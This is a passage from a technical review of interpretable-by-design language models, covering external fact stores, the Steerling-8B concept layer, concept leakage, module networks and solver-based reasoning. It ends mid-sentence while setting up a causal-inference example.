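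Even the 2-point gain is uncertain. On object prediction with 100,000 samples, the model scored 81.0 percent with the best entries put in by hand, but it scored 80.9 percent without help in the main comparison. The scores at 50,000 and 75,000 samples match almost as closely. The gain appears only because the unaided models scored 2 to 3 points lower in this experiment than in the main one. Different test questions may be the reason, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

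A small effect could mean that the lookup was already finding the right entry, that the network could answer correctly without it, or that the entries have little influence on the network's answers. Inserting a true entry can't show which explanation is right, because it supports the same answer as everything else the network has learned. It can only correct wrong answers, and on relation reasoning only one answer in ten was wrong.

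Yu and colleagues could have tested the other nine with false entries, as Abbas and colleagues tested retrieved passages with false dates. Because the entries are text, they could easily change the Eiffel Tower's height to 500 meters, for example, and see whether the model's answer changes to match. They introduce their design with the example of a model that still names Joe Biden as president after Donald Trump has taken office, but they report no experiment in which they correct an entry and ask the question again.

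### Whether the trainable entries stay readable

Anyone can print a trainable entry, because it is still a row of 16 tokens, but the printed text may not mean anything. Training changes these entries to improve the network's predictions and doesn't reward them for being true or grammatical. An entry could become 16 unrelated word fragments whose vectors happen to be useful. An entry that still looked like a sentence could mislead readers more, because they would take it at face value, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's "Trojan explanations".

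The plan is puzzling because Yu and colleagues define implicit knowledge as knowledge that resists explicit statement, then store it as short pieces of text. They update the entries with a moving average, which gradually shifts old content towards new content. This makes sense for vectors but not for token numbers, since token 300 may be a word unrelated to tokens 200 and 400. The method presumably averages vectors and then converts them back into tokens, but the paper doesn't describe that step or report whether people could understand the entries afterwards. Until somebody checks, it is safer to count only the 200,000 frozen entries as an explicit module.

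The team varied the proportion of frozen entries, and 40 percent worked best for most training sizes. This experiment didn't test which entries the model uses to answer. Switching off the trainable and frozen entries separately would have been more informative.

### Models trained to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, go further and try to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. They used language models to extract 54.6 million triples from Wikipedia and inserted a lookup into the training text wherever one of these facts occurs. Before the date in "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, the text now contains a request for (Napoleon, birth date) and the value the database returns.

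The model is trained to predict the request and the rest of the sentence, but not the returned value. It can copy the date from the lookup, so it has little need to memorise it. When the trained model writes a request, a program finds the closest triple and inserts its value into the text. If no triple is close enough, the lookup fails in a way that a designer can detect.

People can read both the request and the reply. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives up the readable request. Its model uses an internal vector as the request, so a person can see what came back and which document it came from, but not what the model requested. In return, the store can hold any short span of text, not just triples. The model also answered more accurately than the paper's rebuilt version of Zhao and colleagues' design on nearly every factual test.

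Both teams switched off the store in a trained model. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same text. Zhao and colleagues' figures come from an earlier version of their paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). All the models are small, with fewer than 400 million weights.

| Test | Ordinary network | With the store | Store switched off |
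|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: accuracy of statements in biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues: completing factual sentences | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues: questions about lesser-known subjects | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues: completing factual sentences | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |

Without the store, the model loses 33 of its 46.5 points on the questions about lesser-known subjects and does slightly worse than the ordinary network, so most of its correct answers evidently depended on the store. On sentence completion, the models still score 38.5 and 27.4 without a lookup. Some of these blanks are easy to guess, such as "actor" in "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian". Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights, so the model can still answer without using the store, though to a lesser extent than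 an ordinary network.

Feldman and colleagues found that most of a larger-data version's mistakes on the lesser-known subjects came from retrieving the wrong text, and very few from misusing the right text. This is consistent with the model's answers following what it retrieves. The model seems to bypass the store mainly by not looking anything up, since forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

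The clearest test of deletion uses TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for some of these authors. A statistical test then couldn't distinguish the model's answers about them from those of a model never trained on them, and its performance on everything else stayed the same. The best rival method, which adjusts the weights to make a model forget, damaged other abilities. Feldman and colleagues report the same success with their own store. However, invented authors are an easier test than a well-known fact such as Napoleon's birthday, because the model can't have read about them elsewhere.

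These lookups could make it possible to trace the facts used in an answer, though no one has yet shown this for ExplicitLM. As with knowledge graphs, the network would still have to infer what caused a particular event. Zhao and colleagues use triples that cover facts about named things, and they describe extending the method to other kinds of knowledge as a challenge.

### Engram: a large memory that people can't read

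The most widely scaled memories of this kind contain no text. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The company has since built Engram into a full model, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that 196 billion of the model's weights belong to it.

Engram looks up short phrases. At each point in a text, it takes the last two or three tokens, such as the end of "Alexander the Great". A fixed formula converts them into row numbers in several large tables, where each row holds a vector learned in training. The network combines the vectors from these rows, multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1, which is low when the combined vector doesn't suit the context, and adds it to its internal state. Because the formula gives the row directly, a lookup takes no longer in a bigger table.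 Different phrases sometimes share a row in one table, but rarely in all of them.

Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off in a trained model. The model kept 29 to 44 percent of its original score on factual benchmarks and 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the facts. They warn, as Heimersheim and Nanda do about deletion in general, that some of the damage may come from putting the network in a state that did not occur in training. But the model kept most of its reading comprehension score, which makes a general breakdown unlikely, and its factual answers clearly depend on Engram.

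Engram may do more than store facts. A network of equal size without it scored 48.8 percent on TriviaQA, compared with 50.7 percent with it, so the ordinary weights would have stored most of the facts anyway. The improvement on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, was larger, at 5 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the lookups replace some of the processing the early layers would otherwise need to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, which leaves more of the network free for reasoning. A person inspecting the table can find the rows for "Princess of Wales", but those rows contain only numbers.

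### Editing a memory to change an answer

In July 2026, Feldman and colleagues described learned memories such as Engram as "not directly inspectable or editable". The second part was soon out of date. In October, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, changed facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar phrase memory, by altering only the memory. One of their examples changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English:

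1. The model writes four other ways of asking for her mother tongue.
2. A program searches for a single shift in the memory's output at her name that makes the model favour "English" in all the wordings.
3. The program divides this shift among the phrase vectors that the wordings use. It changes short and common phrases least, because many other sentences use them too.

After 2,000 such edits, the model favoured the new answer over the old one for 99.5 percent of the edited prompts and 97.0 percent of rewordings the program had not used. On questions about other subjects, such as Montesquieu's native language, it favoured the right answer 85.2 percent of the time, down from 86.8 percent before the edits.

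Cai and colleagues then switched off only the changes belonging to the edited fact, and the edit almost disappeared. Switching off an equal number of unrelated changes had no effect. This is good evidence that the new answer depends on the changes belonging to that fact. The ExplicitLM paper reports no comparable test.

But the program chose the shift because it produced "English". Its success proves that the memory can control the answer, but leaves open whether "French" was stored there before. Meng and colleagues' edits that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome had the same weakness. With a readable store, an experimenter can replace "French" with "English" without looking at the model's output. If the answer then changes, the change was predictable from the entry's meaning, as the fourth question requires.

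An edit can also suppress the old fact without erasing it. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) examines models edited with MEMIT, a later method from Meng and colleagues that changes many facts in the weights at once. Adding a particular prefix to the prompt could bring back the original answer, which regained support in the network's later layers. EngramEdit keeps the original vectors by design and adds its changes on top, so turning those changes off makes the model favour the old answers again. But when Zhao and colleagues deleted an invented author from their database, they tested for a second copy in the weights and found no sign of one.

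## Steerling-8B: a layer of named concepts before the output

ExplicitLM's readable part is a store of facts. In Steerling-8B, a language model from the start-up Guide Labs, the readable part is a layer of named topics, such as "academic and commercial publishing", just before the output. Guide Labs announced the model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026) as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its context, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

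### Concept bottleneck models

The design builds on concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The first stage of such a model turns an input into values for a list of named concepts, and the second stage predicts the answer from those values alone. For example, a film review classifier might estimate the probabilities that a review praises the acting and that it complains about the plot, then use a weighted sum of these values to classify the review. A person can read the values, correct a wrong one and see how the correction affects the prediction.

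*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, the second stage learns from the correct concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the concept values that the first stage produces once trained. In joint training, both stages learn together, so the concept values also adapt to improve the answer. Concept values can be hard (yes or no) or soft (a probability such as 0.7).

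No list of named concepts covers everything a text might contain. In 2024, Guide Labs co-founder Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues therefore added a set of unnamed concepts alongside the named ones in generative models. Steerling also has both sets.

### Splitting a score into three parts

A language model's final state is a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Steerling. The last layer normally compares this state with a vector for each word in the vocabulary and gives the closest matches the highest scores. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, insert a concept module before this comparison, which rebuilds the state as a sum:

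final state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each of the 33,732 known concepts has a name, a learned vector and a value between 0 and 1. The module multiplies each vector by its value and adds up the results. It does the same with about 101,000 unknown concepts, which have no names and which the network develops in training. The residual is whatever the two sums leave out. To keep explanations short, the finished model uses only the top 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time.

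The last layer only multiplies and adds, so every word's score splits exactly into the same three parts. In an invented example, the state has two numbers, (3, 2), and the model must complete "The town flooded because of the" with "rain" or "shops". The vector for "rain" is (1, 0.5) and the vector for "shops" is (0.5, 1).

| Part of the state | Numbers | Score for "rain" | Score for "shops" |
|---|---|---|---|
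| "Weather": 0.8 × (2, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| "Rivers": 0.4 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Unknown concepts | (1.0, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4.0 | 3.5 |

"Rain" leads "shops" by 0.5, and "weather" adds 0.8 more to "rain" than to "shops". A reader can therefore predict from the table that setting "weather" to 0, with everything else held fixed, lowers "rain" to 2.4 and "shops" to 2.7, so the model writes "shops".

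But the module calculates the residual by subtracting the concepts from the original state, so adding it back always restores that state. If the module itself had wrongly given the weather a value of 0, the residual would have grown to (2.0, 0.8), and the scores would still have been 4.0 and 3.5. Mistakes in the concept values therefore cancel out in ordinary use. The values affect the output only when someone changes them without recalculating the residual. The split accounts exactly for the score, but the network below the module has already determined that score.

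An earlier version had no residual, so Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) could write in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that "every prediction must go through concepts", although many of those concepts had no names. Madsen and colleagues compared versions with and without a residual and kept it because the model was considerably less capable without it. They randomly switch the residual off during training to reduce the model's reliance on it, at a rate of 10 percent at first and 30 percent later. Guide Labs describes the residual as a "small correction term" on the software's page.

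### Making the concepts and training on them

Guide Labs needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text, far more than people could write. Its Atlas system produced them in three stages:

1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases, which gave about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.
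3. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts to passages, then labelled the training text.

Steerling's training combines four losses, which are penalties that the computer tries to reduce. The first is for failing to fill in hidden words. Steerling doesn't write strictly from left to right but fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens. The second is for failing to detect the labelled concepts. A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word, so training combines the values at the separate words into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

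1 − (1 − value at word 1) × (1 − value at word 2) × …

With values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 0.64. A third loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out, which shrinks the residual. A fourth penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts so that they don't duplicate each other.

Early in training, the module's values are unreliable, so the correct labels replace them. Madsen and colleagues gradually reduced this replacement to half the time in the main training run, and stopped it entirely by the end of a shorter second run, which they call mid-training.

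### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Madsen and colleagues are unusually precise about what they mean by an interpretable model. They set five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables named in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how much an intervention will change a score, to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention.
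- Interpretation: each variable's description is accurate.
- Coverage: the named variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

These are good conditions, and they correspond closely to the four questions. When someone edits a concept in the module, Steerling meets the second condition exactly for the immediate scores. This doesn't extend to later words, because a changed word alters the text that the network reads next. Nativeness is more doubtful. The known concepts appear in the sum, but the residual cancels any change in how the module calculates them. Madsen and colleagues say their definition doesn't promise "total mechanistic transparency".

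### What Guide Labs measured

Guide Labs made all of the following measurements itself. The main one for coverage, concept contribution, compares the sizes of the parts of a score, ignoring plus and minus signs:

concept contribution = (known + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown + residual)

This share is 3.2 ÷ 4.0, or 80 percent, for "rain" in the example. It averaged 87.6 percent for Steerling after mid-training, leaving 12.4 percent for the residual. It was 89.3 percent after instruction tuning, a final stage in which the model learned to answer requests.

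This figure counts known and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction the known concepts account for. In the example, the known concepts account for 45 percent and the unknown concepts for 35. Concepts can also contribute a large share of a word's score without affecting which word the model chooses. If the unknown concepts added an extra 5 to every word's score, their contribution would rise steeply, but the model would still choose the same word.

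People can name some of the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for typographic errors. These names are interpretations, and they need checking just as explanations of an ordinary network do.

Steerling's concept-detection loss is 0.002, where 0 is perfect, but this figure is hard to interpret. In a test of the labelling network, a passage had only about eight labels out of 33,732. At that rate, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002.

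The human study provides better evidence, but about the library rather than Steerling. Nine people wrote names for lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55 percent of responses, and found them incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated candidate names from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. So the Atlas names generally suit the passages. But Atlas produced them before Steerling existed, so the study can't show that Steerling's "weather" value tracks weather.

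Madsen and colleagues looked at the words whose scores each concept raises most. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, rated how well these words matched the concept's name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. The same model had tagged the passages and named the clusters, so its ratings may share the biases of those tags and names.

### Steering the model by concept

Steering means pushing the model's writing towards or away from a concept. Guide Labs does this by adding the concept's vector to the network's internal state in several layers below the module. Madsen and colleagues tested steering with 72 randomly chosen concepts, having the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens with each one. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and for how well the text read. The researchers combined the two average ratings with a harmonic mean,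 which is low if either average is low.

| Version of the model | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the experimenters steered toward them. Mid-training therefore included short phases that rewarded the model when adding a concept's vector raised that concept's value in the module and made the output favor words typical of the concept.

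This is useful for control but weakens steering as evidence about explanations. Like the edits in EngramEdit, steering shows that a vector can control the output, but not that the concept contributed to an unsteered answer.

When Madsen and colleagues tried to suppress the concept "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting it from the word scores, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. So the concept ordinarily makes those words less likely, which its name doesn't suggest. The researchers now subtract a concept only from the scores of words it makes more likely. This fixes suppression, but the concept still makes the unrelated words less likely in ordinary use, and an explanation that gives only its name omits that effect.

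### An outside test in medical triage

There is little independent evidence about Steerling. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked it to spot dangers in 400 patient messages and case descriptions. In the cases written by a doctor, it caught 47 dangers and missed 85. For each case, they then overrode the values of 20 concepts in the module that were associated with that kind of danger. The best of their simple settings was to put all 20 at zero, which corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections. Setting 20 random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, and the difference was not statistically significant.

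The model uses only 32 of its 33,732 concepts at a time, so 99.9 percent of them are idle by design. This explains nearly all of the 99.92 percent of values below 0.01 that Basu and colleagues cite when they conclude that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's internal state. The result for random concepts is more revealing, because nearly all of them must have been close to zero already. Setting them to zero should have changed almost nothing, yet the model reversed 29 of 47 correct answers. This suggests that its answers were unstable from run to run, which would hide any real effect of the chosen concepts.

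Steerling also barely distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones. Over all 400 cases, it flagged 35 percent of the dangerous ones and 30 percent of the harmless ones. The experiment used the base model, without instruction tuning, and the scoring program recognised only certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". The results are a good reason not to rely on concept edits to correct medical mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the concept values mean what their names suggest.

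### The cost in performance

Guide Labs' most ambitious claim is that interpretability needn't make a model much less capable. Steerling averages 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, about 11 percent below the 57.8 percent average of six open models of similar size from 2023 to early 2025. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Steerling beats Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but is well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3).

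The gap is wider after instruction tuning. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averages 33.6 percent, about 26 percent lower than the 45.4 percent average of five similar models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Steerling scores 49.2 percent and Llama 3 8B scores 78.3 percent.

Neither comparison isolates the concept module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in training data, computing power and how they generate text. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they used too little mathematics and code in Steerling's main training run, and hid too many of the words for much of that run.

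Their scaling experiments are better controlled. They trained small models with and without the module, on the same data, over a thousandfold range of computing power. These included both models that fill in blanks, like Steerling, and ordinary models that predict the next word. With a fixed library, the module's share of the weights shrinks as models grow, from 89 percent in a model with 10 million weights to 4 percent in Steerling. Curves fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, close to the actual 2.72. All four of their interpretability measures also improved with computing power.

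Madsen and colleagues' conclusion that the module imposes a "small, fixed" offset describes their results loosely. In the next-word models, loss fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. This difference matters more as models grow. It favours the models with the module, probably because so large a library hurt the performance of the smallest ones, as Madsen and colleagues suggest. The results are good evidence that the increase in loss doesn't become very large at 8 billion weights, but weak evidence of its size in a model hundreds of times larger.

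### When a concept's value carries more than its name

Information can bypass the named concepts through the unknown concepts or the residual. It can also pass through a named concept whose value encodes more than its name describes, which researchers call leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives the classic demonstration. A model classified digits as odd or even using two concepts, "4" and "5". The images contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts should have been useless. Yet soft values (probabilities) predicted the answer better than hard ones (yes or no). Images of a 6 and a 9 might get slightly different low values for "4", and the second stage can learn to use that difference to predict the answer.

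*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

leakage = H(answer, given hard values) − H(answer, given hard and soft values)

where H is the remaining uncertainty. Suppose every film review in a collection mentions the acting, and half the reviews are favourable. The hard value is always "yes", which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the verdict, as with a coin toss. If the soft value happens to be 0.7 for every favourable review and 0.9 for every unfavourable one, the uncertainty drops to zero and the leakage is one bit. Someone who reads "mentions the acting: 0.9" has no way of knowing that this number means the reviewer disliked the film.

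Leakage also undermines corrections. If a person changes the 0.7 to the correct value, 1, the hidden signal disappears, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that accuracy may then fall. A model can also detect concepts accurately and still have leakage, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). The paper tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on a model's concept values and another on the true concept labels. If the first predicts the answer better, the concept values must contain extra information.

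In language models, the concept labels can cause the problem. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built text classifiers with 208 to 476 concepts proposed by ChatGPT, each tied to one possible answer. Before training, they "corrected" each text's labels by setting a concept to zero if it was tied to a wrong answer for that text. If "overacted" is tied to "negative", a favourable review that complains of overacting gets a zero for that concept. The model is therefore trained to score "overacted" partly on whether a review complains of overacting and partly on whether the review is negative.

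This correction raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.1 to 94.1 percent, close to the 94.6 percent of an ordinary network. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues credit better concept labels, but the labels now contain the answer, so some of the gain is probably leakage. Their faithfulness test wouldn't detect leakage because it measures plausibility, using people's ratings of whether texts matched a concept's name and which of two explanations was better.

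Steerling uses soft values, and a model that relies on its own values can learn to encode extra, hidden information in them. Partly for this reason, Madsen and colleagues substituted correct labels early in training, but they had stopped doing so by the end of mid-training. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would help but might not be enough. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images. Steerling has thousands of concepts, so which 32 are active could convey a great deal.

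The penalty for overlap between known and unknown concepts addresses a different problem, and only for linear relationships. The overlap nearly doubled during instruction tuning, from 1.55 to 2.86. None of Guide Labs' four measures tests whether a concept's value encodes more than the concept's name describes. One test would be to replace the values of Steerling's known concepts with the correct labels, hold the other parts fixed, and measure how much its predictions worsen.

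### Reasoning below the last layer

Even without leakage, the split would begin only after nearly all of the network's computation was done. It can show that "weather" contributed 1.6 to the score for "rain", but not how the network arrived at a value of 0.8 for "weather", or whether that computation involved how rain gets from the sky into the streets.

The concepts are also poorly suited to expressing causes. Madsen and colleagues note that the concepts mostly describe the topics of passages, and a topic has no direction, unlike an arrow in a causal graph. "Rain caused the flood" and "the flood caused the rain" are both about rain and floods, so they could activate the same concepts with the same values.

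Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients to trace a concept's value back to the input. This method replaces an input word with a blank, moves gradually back to the real word, and adds up the effect on the concept along the way. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it might show that "Dallas" raised a concept such as "state capitals", but it wouldn't show whether the network first identified the state as Texas. To test that, an experimenter has to intervene in the layers below the concept module, as Anthropic's researchers did in Claude.

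## Programs and solvers: handing the causal calculation to an explicit procedure

Steerling's named concepts describe what a text is about, but they don't set out the steps that lead to an answer. Other designers make those steps the explicit module. A neural network turns the question into a short program, which the system runs to get the answer. Anyone who doubts the answer can read the program line by line. How much the program explains depends on whether each line runs ordinary code, which always does what its name describes, or another neural network, which may not.

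### Neural module networks

A neural module network answers a question by assembling small networks, each with a named job. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, it runs this program:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The find module should mark every dog, filter should keep the black ones, and count should count them. The sentence is true if the two counts match. People can read the program, but each module is a trained network, and its training often rewards only a correct final answer.

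Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) presented Stack-NMN in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*. The system can learn which modules to use without seeing programs written by experts. They claimed that it was more interpretable than other systems and tested this with human evaluators, who saw which module ran at each step and which part of the image it weighted most, then rated how clear the steps were from 1 to 4. In a separate test, the evaluators guessed whether the system's hidden answer was right, on a set where half the answers were right and half were wrong.

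| System | Clarity (1–4) | Correct guesses by evaluators (%) | System's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained on expert programs | 3.47 | 54.5 | 96.5 |
| Stack-NMN, without expert programs | 3.33 | 62.5 | 93.0 |
| MAC, a network without named modules | 2.46 | 56.5 | 98.9 |

The guesses have a margin of error of about 7 points, so people couldn't reliably predict the successes of the system they rated clearest any better than chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that this version learned to imitate the experts' programs, which "may not actually be how it is solving the problem".

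Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked the modules' outputs directly. Annotators marked what every module should output for 536 examples, each a sentence about a pair of pictures. The researchers then gave the networks the correct programs and compared the modules' actual outputs with the annotations. The best possible score on their scale was 0.89.

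| Version | Accuracy (%) | Match between modules and their names (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful count module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Simple count module | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Simple count, with find and filter pretrained on labelled pictures | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module's words isolated | 68.7 | 0.47 |

In the first version, the network answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly, although its modules mostly didn't do what their names described. The powerful count module had access to the picture as well as the output of find and filter, so it could do their work itself. In one case, find produced meaningless output and count still gave the right number, three. Modules also received information from neighboring words. In a language model, the vector for "car" in "red car" contains traces of "red", so find[car] may mark only the red cars and leave filter with nothing to do. To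 isolate the words, the rest of the sentence was blanked out before a module received its own word.

Pretraining the *find* and *filter* modules on labelled pictures raised the match from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy. Isolating the words as well raised it to 0.47, about half of the possible score, but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Some of the shortfall is probably due to poor recognition rather than modules performing each other's functions, since *find* scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins.

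A text version answered questions about written passages. Its designers deliberately included a module called extract-answer, which bypasses the intermediate steps and picks the answer straight from the passage. Removing it made the other modules' outputs more accurate (their error fell from 9.5 to 6.9) but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Training the modules on correct intermediate outputs improved both, reducing the error from 11.2 to 6.5 and raising the answer score slightly. It also helped the system answer questions about minimums when its training had covered only maximums. On the picture task, however, the versions with more faithful modules did no better on unfamiliar programs.

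### Modules that should specialise by themselves

Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, tried to get modules to divide the work without specifying how. They drew on a principle from causal theory that the world consists of separate mechanisms that don't affect one another. Their "independent causal language models" consist of several modules built from the language model Llama 2 7B. A router groups inputs by similarity and sends each group to its own specialist module, while a general module processes every input. The last layer combines the outputs of the general module and the active specialist. Training penalizes information shared between these two modules.

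In one task, ACRE, the system must work out a causal rule from a few examples. Each puzzle has versions in plain English and versions in symbols. The router separated the puzzles by this difference in format, which has nothing to do with causes. The modules' internal states also stayed correlated, more so in testing than in training. Gendron and colleagues conclude that all the modules still relied mainly on a shared mechanism from Llama 2's original training.

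The accuracy figures fit that conclusion. On the English puzzles, the general module alone scored 89.1 percent and the matching specialist 87.1, so either could solve most of them without the other. Knowing which specialist the router chose therefore explains little about the answer. The combined system scored 65.3 percent on these puzzles, below the 83.2 percent of a single fine-tuned Llama 2, but it beat that model on the symbolic puzzles (95.0 percent against 89.1). Each result comes from one training run.

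### Replacing the modules with a solver

If ordinary code does the work, readers can be sure that a step named "count" actually counts. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) splits the task into two stages. A language model translates the question into a program with comments in plain English, and a deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same input, runs the program to get the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023) does this for logic puzzles and guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

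That condition combines two different things. If the language model translates a question wrongly, the program still faithfully shows how the solver reached its answer, but the answer is to a different question. Even when the translation is right, the program doesn't show why the language model wrote it. In the extreme case, a model could work out "yes" in its weights and write a program that only prints "yes". The final answer would then depend entirely on the program, but the program wouldn't explain how the model reached it.

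### How often the translation goes wrong

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that fail to run from those that run but encode the wrong problem. Users are less likely to notice the second kind of error because the program runs without crashing, just as a correct one would.

The size of the problem varies greatly between systems. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured it on 227 university-level statements that eight systems translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One system, an agent with tools, produced valid Lean for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two language models that judged the meaning accepted only 57.7 percent. Human reviewers checked the rejected translations and confirmed errors in 23.8 percent of all the statements, so more than a quarter of the agent's valid translations had the wrong meaning. For two other models, the reviewers confirmed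 only 4 of 54 rejections, so most of these models' apparent errors were the judges' mistakes.

Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models wrote code for a solver that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. After up to three rounds of repair, all of Claude's code ran, but 25.5 percent of its classifications were wrong.

*FaithformBench* (2026) tests for two translation faults: error induction, which turns a true statement into a false one, and silent correction, which turns a false statement into a true one. Silent correction defeats the purpose of using a solver to check an argument. If the translator replaces a false step with the true version, the solver will approve the corrected argument instead of the original. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which tested two models on 303 logic problems, warns that language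 models acting as judges catch invented premises but miss subtler changes.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a way to check a model's translation of a rule into logic without a known correct translation. The model translates the rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. The paper tests this method on Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that failed the check had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. Disagreement is a useful warning and stronger evidence than agreement, because a model that misreads "may" as "must" in the first translation will keep "must" in the later ones.

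### How CLadder makes causal questions with known answers

For causal questions, the usual test is CLadder, a generator that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023. Its name refers to Pearl's ladder. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) and Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, describe it, the generator works like this:

1. It picks a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, such as treatment and recovery.
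2. It picks probabilities for them.
3. It picks one of ten types of question, which between them cover association, intervention and counterfactuals.
4. A program calculates the correct answer, yes or no, from the graph and the probabilities.
5. A template turns the graph, the relevant numbers and the question into English.

A system that reversed the fifth step perfectly and passed the result to the same program would get every question right. CARE-CA scored 63 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

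### A worked example: does the treatment help?

In this invented example, half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half have a mild illness. Of the treated patients, 80 percent are severe, compared with 20 percent of the untreated. The recovery rates are:

| | Severe | Mild | All patients in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Untreated | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The last column weights each group by its size, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 for the treated. The treatment looks helpful in both groups but harmful overall, because doctors gave it mostly to the patients least likely to recover.

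A solver with the right causal graph corrects for this. The graph has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. The solver's trace would look roughly like this:

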